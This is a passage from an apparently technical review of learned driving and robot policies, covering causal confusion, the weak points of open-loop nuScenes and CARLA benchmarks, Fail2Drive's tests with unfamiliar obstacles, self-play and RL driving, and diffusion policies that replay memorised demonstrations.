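The share of drives that failed this way rose with the amount of training data. The researchers compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and in most conditions those trained on 10 hours drove best. All the recordings came from one small town, and longer recordings mostly added the same simple driving. In CoinRun, more training levels helped because each new level was different. The driving policies also reacted better to cars of a common model and colour than to rarer ones.

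To remedy this, the researchers trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This forces the image-processing layers to pick up visual cues to speed, such as free road ahead or a traffic light, and makes the policy depend less on the speedometer. The table gives the percentage of successful drives without and with this change.

| Traffic | Training conditions: without / with | New town and weather: without / with |
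|---|---|---|
| None | 92% / 97% | 66% / 90% |
| Regular | 72% / 83% | 54% / 56% |
| Dense | 28% / 42% | 13% / 24% |

Closed-loop driving improved in every condition, though hardly at all in regular traffic in the new town. Some cars still stayed stopped, and Codevilla and colleagues say the change is not a final solution. Two policies that differed only in their random seed also drove very differently: one had many more collisions with other vehicles, and the other tended to stop even when there was no threat.

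### Sixty days of human driving

The CARLA recordings covered one small town, and a larger, more varied set might have prevented these faults. But in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), plain imitation was not enough even with about 30 million examples of real driving, equal to 60 days of continuous driving, from the self-driving car company Waymo. The car would get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it. The task was also made easier, because a separate system detected the road, traffic lights and other road users and drew them on a plan viewed from above. The network only had to choose the car's path for the next two seconds.

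The network's input included a trail of the car's own positions over the last 8 seconds. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network can "cheat" by simply extending this trail. It may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, in which case it will never stop when it is driving the car. They therefore deleted the trail, except for the current position, from a random half of the training examples.

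To teach the network to recover from mistakes, the researchers altered recorded paths by shifting the car up to half a metre and turning it up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back. Pomerleau had done much the same for ALVINN. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the researchers penalised the network for predicting a path that did either. In a random half of the examples, they ignored the human's path and trained the network only on these penalties and a few related objectives.

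Bansal and colleagues tested five versions in closed-loop simulation, adding the changes one after another, with 20 variations of each situation. The first version, which had only the deleted trails, never recovered when it started off course on a bend, and it hit a parked car about half the time. Versions with the altered paths recovered at least half the time. The final version always recovered and hit the parked car in 10 per cent of cases, though some of those collisions may have been unavoidable. However, when it came up fast behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to pass and clipped the edge of the road. A version that simply gave imitation half its usual weight did better in that situation.

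On 10,000 held-out recordings, the first version had a smaller path error than the final one, although it drove much worse.

The altered paths and penalties clearly improved closed-loop driving. The effect of deleting the trail is unknown, because all five versions used this deletion. Two other groups tested similar methods on simpler tasks. De Haan and colleagues found that hiding random inputs during training helped on the hill task, the hopping robot and one of three Atari games, though less than their own remedy did. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, five of the six robots did worse with past frames randomly hidden than with ordinary imitation using two frames. Those robots needed the past frames to work out their speed.

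Bansal and colleagues also removed inputs from the final version to see what it responded to. They ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the car behaved correctly in all of them. This is much better evidence than a low path error, because a network that had learned to stop at certain junctions regardless of the sign would also have stopped without it. But 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, and the test covered only two cues.

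### Planners with no cameras

By 2023, most research on planning directly from camera images used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The usual test is open-loop. The planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds and is scored on its average error and how often the path would hit something.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a planning network without camera input. The network had three layers and fewer than 300,000 weights, and it received 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions, speed, acceleration and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison, and 1.03 for UniAD, another leading planner. Its predicted paths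 hit something in 0.19 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for VAD and 0.31 per cent for UniAD.

Part of the explanation is that a car accelerating by 1 metre per second every second travels only 4.5 metres farther in three seconds than it would at a steady speed. The command also contains some information about the correct path, because the researchers set it to "left" or "right" whenever the human driver later moved more than 2 metres to that side. Other planners in the comparison also received such a command.

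The collision figures can't distinguish between the best planners. VAD and the network without cameras differ by two or three cases out of 4,819. With the usual grid of half-metre squares, about 2 per cent of the human driver's paths also count as collisions, although the human hit nothing. Zhai and colleagues describe their network as a toy that could not drive in the real world.

The past positions in that network's input came from a human driver, and a planner driving the car would not have them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed them in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and called the resulting network Ego-MLP. They also added a new measure, the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road. The table compares Ego-MLP with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed, and with UniAD and VAD with and without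 data on the car's own motion.

| Planner | Path error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

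On path error, even a rule of always driving straight beat both planners that had only cameras. Li and colleagues found that 73.9 per cent of the data is straight-ahead driving, for which a planner needs almost nothing beyond the car's current motion. Cameras help more with staying on the road, which the usual scores did not measure. When UniAD's optional final step adjusted its paths to avoid other vehicles, the usual collision rate fell from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent, but the share of paths that crossed the road edge rose from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent.

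These comparisons show that the standard nuScenes scores don't distinguish a planner that uses its cameras well from one that has no cameras. They don't show that UniAD or VAD ignores its cameras, because two planners can get the same score in different ways. To find out which inputs a planner uses, one has to change them.

Li and colleagues tested the version of VAD that uses both cameras and data on its own motion, replacing every camera image with a blank one. The model could no longer detect any objects, yet its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. They conclude that its planning was largely unaffected, but collisions rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and road-edge crossings from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent, increases of about 60 and 50 per cent. The cameras evidently did help with planning, mostly in the minority of cases where they were needed.

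Changing the speed reading had a far larger effect. With a reading of zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, and its path error three seconds ahead was 8.48 metres. When the reading was halved or raised by half, the error was about 4.4 metres, roughly half as much. The length of the planned path was therefore nearly proportional to the reading, even though the images had not changed. Li and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a safety risk. It is a risk if the speedometer fails, but any sound planner must use the car's speed, so the sensitivity alone does not prove causal confusion. The blank-image test is stronger evidence, because a planner should not produce a confident path with no view of the road.

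No planner drove in these tests, but the results help explain why UniAD drove so badly in Wang, Jiang and colleagues' closed-loop comparison despite its small path error.

### The same past, a different destination

A car that has driven straight for the past second will usually continue straight, so a policy can often predict correctly from the car's history alone. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) removed this advantage in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* by keeping the history and changing the car's destination. They took 3,888 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and added goals that required turning, changing lanes or continuing straight, which gave about 9,100 tests. A policy that responded only to the history would take the same path whatever the goal, so it could reach roughly one goal per scene, or 43 per cent of the total.

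Zhou and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in a simulator where the other vehicles reacted to the car. They first used MTR, an imitation-trained model that predicts six possible paths, and at each step the car followed the path that ended nearest the goal. They then used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a new policy that received MTR's internal features, the car's position and speed, and the goal. It earned rewards for making progress, reaching the goal, and avoiding collisions and road edges.

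| Outcome with changed goals | Imitation only | Imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| Collided | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Left the road | 8.9% | 26.8% |
| Got stuck | 44.7% | 1.3% |

The policy trained with RL must have used the goals, because it reached more of them than a policy that ignored them could have. But it is doubtful that it drove better. It almost never got stuck, but about half of its drives ended in a collision or off the road, compared with a quarter for imitation alone. With the original goals, arrivals also rose, from 51.0 to 58.0 per cent, as did collisions, from 12.2 to 27.3 per cent. These figures contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that their method makes policies significantly safer. Making the penalties for collisions and leaving the road five times as large did not reduce the combined rate of the two.

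The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of copying. MTR learned to predict where a vehicle would go, not to drive to a goal, and only the policy with RL received the goal as an input. Some of the imitation planner's failures may have occurred because it had never had to follow a goal. The features learned by imitation were still useful, since a policy trained with RL alone reached only 4.1 per cent of the goals after the same number of passes through the training scenes.

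### Adjusting for the surroundings

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to remove spurious associations while VAD trains. In one of their examples, a planner learns to slow down at every junction because other cars usually brake there. It may then slow down at empty junctions and react late to a car that brakes on an open road.

Their method is based on a formula called backdoor adjustment. If z stands for the surroundings, then

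P(brake | do(cue)) = sum over z of P(brake | cue, z) × P(z).

Suppose the human driver brakes in 90 per cent of frames at junctions and 5 per cent of frames elsewhere, whether or not there is a billboard. Junctions make up 20 per cent of all frames but 80 per cent of the frames with a billboard. The driver therefore brakes in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5 = 73 per cent of the frames with a billboard. The adjusted figure weights the same braking rates by the share of junctions in all frames, which gives 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 22 per cent. The adjusted figure for frames without a billboard is also 22 per cent, so the billboard has no effect on braking.

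This calculation works only if someone knows that junctions matter and if some billboards stand away from them. Tang and colleagues identify the kinds of surroundings without hand labels. They run an already trained VAD over the training data, cluster its internal features, and use the centre of each cluster to represent one kind of surroundings. Then they train a new network that estimates the part of each feature that the surroundings could predict and subtracts it. If the first VAD failed to separate junctions from other places, the clusters might not separate them either, and the adjustment would miss the association.

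Tang and colleagues report state-of-the-art planning accuracy and safety on nuScenes, and greater robustness to noisy inputs. Their nuScenes measures are path error and collision rate in open loop. A network without cameras also did well on these measures, so the result doesn't establish that closed-loop driving improved. They adjust the features for objects, the map and other road users, but not the car's own speed, which had the largest effect on VAD's plans when Li and colleagues altered its inputs.

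## Driving policies on unfamiliar simulated roads and obstacles

Researchers can change one object on a simulated road and let the policy drive, which recordings such as nuScenes don't allow. Most of these experiments use the CARLA simulator, which renders the images a car's cameras would record, imitates LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and controls the other traffic.

### Tests that repeat the training scenarios

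CARLA's maps are numbered towns. Routes through them contain scripted events called scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. CARLA's current official test, Leaderboard 2.0, has 38 kinds of scenario. Policies usually train on the same kinds of scenario as in the test, with the same few 3D models of cones, signs and vehicles.

The popular benchmark Bench2Drive has 220 routes across all of CARLA's towns, each about 150 metres long with one scenario. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) classes it as a training benchmark because the policies have already trained in those towns. A policy could pass its roadworks scenarios by working out which lane is free, or by changing lanes whenever it detects CARLA's usual warning sign and cones. The results would be the same, so they wouldn't show which method the policy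 used.

The 20 official validation routes are harder. They are in Town13, where policies are not supposed to train, and average 12.4 kilometres with around 100 scenarios each. Scores are low, partly because CARLA calculates the driving score by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction. A policy that completes a route but commits one infraction in each tenth of it, each with a penalty factor of 0.65, scores about 1.3%.

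Whole route: 100 × 0.65¹⁰ = 1.3.

First fifth only: 20 × 0.65² = 8.5.

The policy would score more by giving up early. Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score that corrects this.

### Habits of the simulated expert

CARLA has no human drivers to imitate, so researchers record a privileged planner instead. The usual choice is PDM-Lite, a program of hand-written rules. It predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, proposes a speed, and stops if its planned movement would hit one of them. It shifts a section of its path towards the next lane to get round an obstacle. In *CaRL*, a study of reinforcement learning for driving, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out that the simulator also gives PDM-Lite the type and settings of the coming scenario, information that no camera could supply.

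An expert can drive almost perfectly and still provide poor training examples. By default, PDM-Lite slowed down for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked cars, so the reason for braking was often barely visible in the recorded images. Zimmerlin and colleagues made it brake later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from a pedestrian who was by then in plain view. Policies trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the expert's own collision rate had not changed.

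The driving policy TransFuser++ combines a camera with LiDAR. When it moved into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks, it planned to return to its own lane only while the cones were in the camera image. Once they left the image, it planned to stay in the oncoming lane and often collided with traffic, even though the LiDAR still detected the cones.

A standard way of balancing the training data also made the driving worse. It gave the least weight to frames with a target speed of zero, because they were the most common. Many of these frames show the car waiting at a red light, but others show it stopping for a pedestrian. Removing the weights raised the driving score on short Town13 routes from 82 to 85.

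### PlanT 2.0 with and without the test town

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained PlanT 2.0 to imitate PDM-Lite. PlanT 2.0 is itself a privileged planner. Instead of images, it receives the true position, size, orientation and speed of nearby road users and some other objects, along with the route and a simple map of the lanes, so any collisions can't be due to misreading a camera image.

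On the official validation routes, it had a normalised driving score of 28.6, compared with 61.6 for PDM-Lite. However, its training data included Town13. A second version trained without that town scored 13.4, 53 per cent lower than the first. It still completed 83.4 per cent of the route on average, compared with 90.6 per cent for the first version, so most of the loss came from additional infractions.

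Removing Town13 also made the second version's training data less varied. Town13 had supplied almost 40 per cent of the examples, and the researchers repeated examples from the other towns to keep the dataset the same size. Removing an equal share of examples from other towns would have shown how much of the fall was due to Town13 itself.

PlanT 2.0 achieved a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, close to its expert's 97.0. It scored 93.3 without the lane map, and the difference from 92.4 is well within the variation between training runs. Evidently a policy could pass most of these scenarios without knowing the lane layout.

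### Moving the cones

Gerstenecker and colleagues altered scenes to find out which cues PlanT 2.0 relied on when planning its path. When they moved roadworks from the car's lane into the opposite lane, the policy still planned to swerve, as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path for roadworks beside the road. When they put the roadworks back in the car's lane but removed the cones, leaving the large warning sign, it planned to drive straight on.

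The recordings also contain little variety in the shape of the swerve, because PDM-Lite always changes lanes in much the same way. When the researchers placed the car closer to the obstacle, where it needed a steeper path, PlanT 2.0 planned the usual gradual lane change and would have hit the obstacle.

The car's own rotation was another misleading cue. In four scenarios where oncoming traffic prevented the car from passing an obstacle, the researchers turned the car on the spot. At a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although traffic was still coming. PDM-Lite starts to turn only when the road is clear, so in the recordings the road is nearly always clear when the car is turned. This is causal confusion, since the rotation results from the expert's earlier decision to go. Adding training examples with small shifts and rotations, much as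 Pomerleau did for ALVINN, reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

The researchers had left the car's speed out of the inputs because it led to causal confusion in preliminary experiments. When they raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the policy planned to stop closer to the pedestrian, apparently because it used the limit as a proxy for the missing speed input.

One of PlanT 2.0's failures involved how the CARLA simulator times events. In the recordings, a particular arrangement of parked cars always came before one of them pulled out, and PlanT 2.0 learned to brake before the car moved. But CARLA uses the approaching car's speed to decide when to start the event, so braking early delayed it. The policy then ended up beside a car that was still parked, which had never happened in training. At distances below 6 metres it planned to drive on at 36 kilometres per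 hour, and the two cars collided.

### One change per pair of routes

Altered scenes chosen to expose faults don't show how often those faults matter. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built the *Fail2Drive* benchmark to measure this. It consists of 100 pairs of routes in Town13, averaging 219 metres in length. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses an ordinary CARLA scenario, or none, and the other introduces a single change. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on one route and an animal on the other. The benchmark has 17 new classes of scenario, which policies may not train on.

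The researchers ran each of seven policies, all trained by imitation, three times. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model pretrained on images and text and adapted to output actions, in this case for a car. The table shows the percentage of routes each policy completed without an infraction.

| Policy | Main input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Fall in points | Fall in per cent |
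|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8 |
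| Extended PDM-Lite | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The learned policies' success rates fell by an average of 15 percentage points on the changed routes, a relative fall of 22.8 per cent. SimLingo's fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, a drop of 24.3 points, or 30.6 per cent in relative terms. TCP and HiP-AD had almost the same relative fall, but HiP-AD lost nearly twice as many points as TCP. Orion had the smallest fall by either measure, but four other policies completed more of the changed routes.

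PDM-Lite's performance fell only slightly, which shows that nearly all the changed routes were passable. The researchers had added rules for the new scenarios, so the result is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better.

Bench2Drive scores predicted these results poorly. Among the three strongest sensor-based policies, HiP-AD had the highest Bench2Drive driving score, followed by SimLingo and TransFuser++. On the changed routes, their driving scores were in the reverse order, from 75.4 for TransFuser++ to 67.1 for HiP-AD. HiP-AD was also the weakest of the three on the ordinary routes, so the changes alone don't explain the reversal.

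### What transferred and what failed

Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the changes into four kinds. For each kind, they combined the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is low if either is low. The table shows the percentage change in this score for the four policies that did best on ordinary routes.

| What the changed route required | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
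|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant objects | +4.1 | −5.9 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −4.4 |
| Slowing or stopping for unfamiliar objects | −5.6 | −9.0 | −7.8 | −6.2 | −7.2 |
| Steering around unfamiliar obstacles | −27.1 | −32.2 | −30.6 | −44.4 | −33.6 |
| Behaviour rarely or never shown in training | −46.6 | −64.2 | −43.9 | −59.7 | −53.6 |

The policies mostly ignored crowds on the pavement, roadworks outside their lane and printed pictures of children. PlanT 2.0 was the most prone to unnecessary reactions. It swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line, about where CARLA puts the cones at roadworks.

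Slowing down also transferred well. Snow or stickers on stop signs did not affect three of the four policies. The fourth, SimLingo, had stop-sign infractions in 33 per cent of scenarios, up from 6 per cent, but it still recognised the signs and was penalised for stopping too far from the line. When animals replaced pedestrians, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did.

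Steering around unfamiliar objects blocking the lane was much harder, with combined scores between 11 and 23 out of 100, even when the objects were large and visible to both camera and LiDAR. At roadworks, the policies relied on different cues. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 without the main warning sign, while PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were missing and only the sign remained. Both were trained to imitate PDM-Lite, whose recordings always showed the sign and cones together, so a policy could learn to rely on either one.

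The models did worst in situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the car had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5 per cent and TransFuser++'s by 26.7 per cent. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

Another scenario put a wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four policies' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a car in it. TransFuser++ failed too, although a printed picture doesn't affect its LiDAR. SimLingo also hit pedestrians walking along the road ahead of it in 87 per cent of cases, and its written description often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

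These last falls are partly due to the design of the pairs. For blocked roads, walls and pedestrians walking in the lane, the ordinary route has no scenario, so the comparison is between an obstacle and an empty road. The falls therefore reflect the difficulty of dealing with any obstacle, as well as with an unfamiliar one. The pairs that replace a pedestrian with an animal, or a standard obstacle with a new one, isolate the effect of unfamiliarity better. Results for a single class also rest on few locations, because the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, or about six pairs per class.

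### Why true object positions did not save PlanT 2.0

PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall in success rate of the seven policies, even though it received true object positions. These positions prevent mistakes about where an object is, but the policy still learns how to respond to it from CARLA's recordings, which contain few kinds of obstacle.

Suppose every set of cones in the training data stands in the car's lane, and the expert always moves 3.5 metres to the left. Two rules would then fit the data perfectly:

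1. If there are cones ahead, move 3.5 metres to the left.
2. If an object overlaps the planned path, choose a path that avoids it.

Unlike the first rule, the second uses the exact position of the cones. Training does not favour the second rule, because the position never varies in a way that affects the expert's action. More accurate position data would not change this.

PlanT 2.0's training made the problem worse. Gerstenecker and colleagues included stationary objects in its inputs only if they came from roadworks scenarios, because no others mattered in standard CARLA, so an object of this type always meant roadworks. The recordings included trucks and vans, but no fully blocked road where the expert had to stop and wait.

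Missing inputs may explain some of the failures. During training, PlanT 2.0 received data on pedestrians only while they were moving. If the researchers kept that filter for Fail2Drive, a group of pedestrians who paused in the road would have disappeared from the model's inputs. But missing inputs can't explain the swerve around the mailbox, because the mailbox must have been in the inputs for the model to react to it. They also can't explain the planned swerve around roadworks in the opposite lane.

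PDM-Lite's habits don't fully explain the failures either. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *BLUE* that HiP-AD had imitated a different expert, Think2Drive, and it did just as badly on the unfamiliar obstacles. CARLA's limited variety of obstacles is a likelier common cause. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend adding new obstacles and more varied expert driving to the training data. They have not yet shown how much this would help, though in CoinRun a small share of varied levels made a large difference.

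### Policies trained by self-play

A policy trained by RL learns from the results of its own mistakes. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, uses self-play, in which one network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 at a time, and learns from all of them.

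The researchers used eight maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total, which the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored. They also varied the size of each vehicle and the weights in its reward, so some drivers were cautious and others ran red lights. They discarded up to 80 per cent of the training samples, those in which the action turned out about as well as expected, to concentrate training on unusual situations. The policy received noisy positions of lanes and road users as numbers, not camera images.

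Without further training, the policy beat the previous best results on nuPlan, Waymax and an older version of the CARLA leaderboard. The first two reconstruct short scenes from recordings of real traffic, and the policy drives in them. It had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes and 187 in Waymax's 44,097. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five of the 187 in Waymax. They attributed the 15 in nuPlan to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or the behaviour of other road users. These are their own judgements, but they released videos of the incidents.

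The benchmarks differ in how unfamiliar their roads were to the policy. GIGAFLOW's training maps came from CARLA, as Jaeger and colleagues note, so the CARLA result is weak evidence that the policy generalises to new roads. nuPlan and Waymax are better tests because they have maps of real cities, different rules for controlling traffic, and errors from real sensors. In Waymax, however, the route given to the policy may reveal which lane the human driver chose.

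Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested blocked roads. When an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway, only drivers in the right-hand lane got through early in training. After about 90 million kilometres of training, every simulated driver had learned to merge safely. The finished policy could choose another route when an obstruction appeared 156 metres ahead.

These tests resemble Fail2Drive's blocked roads but are easier for the policy. GIGAFLOW represents every stationary obstacle as a vehicle that doesn't move, so the policy doesn't have to handle unfamiliar shapes or missing signs. The policy had also driven around accidents and obstructions during training, whereas Fail2Drive's policies had never been trained on a completely blocked road.

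The reported average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents for GIGAFLOW was measured in GIGAFLOW itself, with the same network controlling all the road users and the reward settings chosen for safety. It therefore measures reliability in conditions close to training, not in new ones. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the results with other software, but the resulting policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance. Since the training process also differed, this doesn't refute the original result.

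Self-play still needs varied roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a driving score of 0.312 after training on 10 maps, 0.868 after 1,000 and 0.908 after 50,000. Over the same range, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 46.2 to 4.9 per cent. CoinRun showed a similar pattern. But GIGAFLOW got good results from only eight maps, possibly because the simulator kept changing the maps' shapes and sent road users to destinations all over them.

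### CaRL and the choice of reward

Jaeger and colleagues' policy, CaRL, learned by ordinary RL, without controlling the other road users. Like PlanT 2.0, it is a privileged planner. At each step its reward is

share of the route just completed × penalty factors − penalty for a serious infraction.

CaRL's reward depends on completing the route. Factors below 1 reduce it for faults such as speeding, and a collision ends the drive. It replaced a more detailed reward from an earlier policy called Roach, which rewarded the policy at every step for driving at the right speed and counted standing still at a red light as right. Because CARLA's lights are red most of the time, some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red one. Reinforcement learning thus avoids an expert's habits, but a badly chosen reward can create new ones. Under CaRL's reward, a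 policy gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

On longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes, CaRL had a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach and 73 for PDM-Lite. CaRL had trained on the same seven kinds of scenario used in the benchmark, which also allows training in the test towns. Jaeger and colleagues say they did not investigate new towns. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well CaRL handles unfamiliar roads or obstacles.

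A second CaRL policy was trained in nuPlan, which can either replay the recorded movements of other vehicles or let them react to the policy's car. Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, scored 89.6 with replayed traffic and 82.7 with reactive traffic, while CaRL scored 91.3 and 90.6 respectively. This supports the idea that practice in a simulator makes a policy less dependent on traffic behaving exactly as recorded, although the two planners also differ in design.

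None of these RL tests presents the same problems as Fail2Drive:

| Test | Roads | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 without Town13 | A town left out of training | The town |
| Fail2Drive | The same location for both routes in a pair | Objects, their arrangement or the behaviour required |
| GIGAFLOW's policy on nuPlan and Waymax | Real-world maps | Roads, traffic behaviour and sensor errors |
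| CaRL on longest6 v2 | Towns open to training | Little, since the kinds of scenario are the same |

The Fail2Drive comparison did not include GIGAFLOW's policy or CaRL. The two policies' good scores elsewhere don't show that they could handle a road blocked by hay bales, particularly if they had to detect the bales with a camera.

### Later policies and more realistic images

Scores on familiar CARLA scenarios have continued to rise. Ling and colleagues' BLUE adds a small network that controls when SimLingo generates text before choosing an action. Ling and colleagues found that text improved driving on 14.5 per cent of Bench2Drive routes and made it worse on 23.6 per cent. Generating it selectively raised the success rate from 67.3 to 76.2 per cent. Because Bench2Drive uses CARLA's standard scenarios, that gain is not evidence that BLUE does better with the obstacles SimLingo failed to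 handle.

Self-play is also moving towards camera input. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on rendered images, using a version of DAgger in a fast simulator. Researchers can therefore test whether self-play policies cope with unfamiliar appearances, which they could not do with GIGAFLOW's numerical inputs.

CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, so Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simulator. Newer simulators such as NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from real camera recordings and can render them from new positions, so a policy can drive through them in closed loop. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, these simulators don't yet offer a wide variety of unfamiliar objects and behaviour or a way to isolate the cause of a failure. It is therefore still hard to combine realistic images with carefully controlled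 unfamiliar obstacles in one test.

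## Robots: replayed demonstrations and transfer to new objects, rooms and machines

Some of the most successful robot policies are large networks trained on few demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that a typical diffusion policy has over 100 million weights but trains on only 50 to 200 demonstrations of a task. Engineers commonly train for so long that the error on held-out demonstrations is high, the classic sign of overfitting, but the robot still performs well. He, Liu and colleagues think this works because the policy memorises the demonstrated movements and replays them.

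### How a diffusion policy chooses a movement

A diffusion policy produces a short movement, such as the next 16 positions of the robot's hand, by removing noise in steps:

1. The policy starts with 16 random positions.
2. The network receives these positions and the current camera images, and estimates the noise in each position.
3. The policy subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a little new noise.
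4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a clean movement remains.
5. The robot carries out the movement, takes new images and starts again.

One round of noise removal is

next movement = α × (current movement − γ × estimated noise + new noise),

where a fixed schedule sets α, γ and the amount of new noise. To train the network, engineers add known noise to demonstrated movements and have it estimate that noise.

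Different random starting positions can lead to different movements. If some demonstrators went round an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy can follow either route. A network trained by ordinary regression would predict the average of the two routes and steer into the obstacle.

Like the diffusion models that generate images, these policies can memorise a small training set. He et al. show this with points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million weights produced only the 20 points it was trained on, while the same kind of network trained on 100,000 points produced new ones all along the outline.

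### Thirty cups and a picture of a cat

To test for memorisation on a real robot arm, He and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. They placed the cup at a different point on an evenly spaced grid each time, leaving a square in the middle empty. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist.

They compared each movement of the trained policy with all the demonstrations, using the score

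similarity = 1 − (distance to the closest demonstration) / (distance between the two closest demonstrations).

If the two closest demonstrations are 10 centimetres apart and the robot's path is 1 centimetre from one of them, the score is 0.9. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5.

With the cup in a training position, the scores were close to 1. A policy that had learned to grasp cups in general would also repeat a successful movement there, so these scores alone aren't evidence of memorisation. With the cup between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations. If it had learned how the movement should vary with the cup's position, it would have blended neighbouring demonstrations.

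The policy also replayed demonstrations when the researchers added objects to the scene or showed it a picture of a cat or a dog. For unfamiliar images, it mostly replayed one or two of the 30 movements. The score measures only how closely a movement matches a demonstration, and He and colleagues do not claim that the replayed movements were good.

### When a lookup table is enough

If the policy works like a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform just as well. He et al. built one called ALT. A small network turns the camera images and the hand's position into a list of numbers, and ALT finds the training moment with the most similar list and replays the movement recorded from that point. If nothing in the training set is similar enough, it flags the scene as unfamiliar.

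| Method | Success with cup in training positions | Time to choose a movement |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 seconds |
| ALT | 100% | 0.009 seconds |
| Lookup by comparing pixels | 63.3% | 0.09 seconds |

ALT matched the diffusion policy while taking 0.34% as long. The lookup that compared raw pixels always found the right demonstration for a training image but often failed when controlling the robot, probably because live images differed slightly from recorded ones. So even a policy that only replays movements must generalise enough to match a new image to a similar recorded scene.

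A robot that replays demonstrations can also correct some mistakes. It looks again after each short movement, so if it has drifted, it can switch to another demonstration or another part of the same one.

He and colleagues conclude that memorising is beneficial when demonstrations are too few to learn how movements should vary. Their results show that memorising is good enough for grasping a cup in familiar positions. They did not compare the policy with one that successfully blends demonstrations, so they can't show that replay is better than generalising. They also acknowledge that they tested only small datasets and had to tune ALT carefully.

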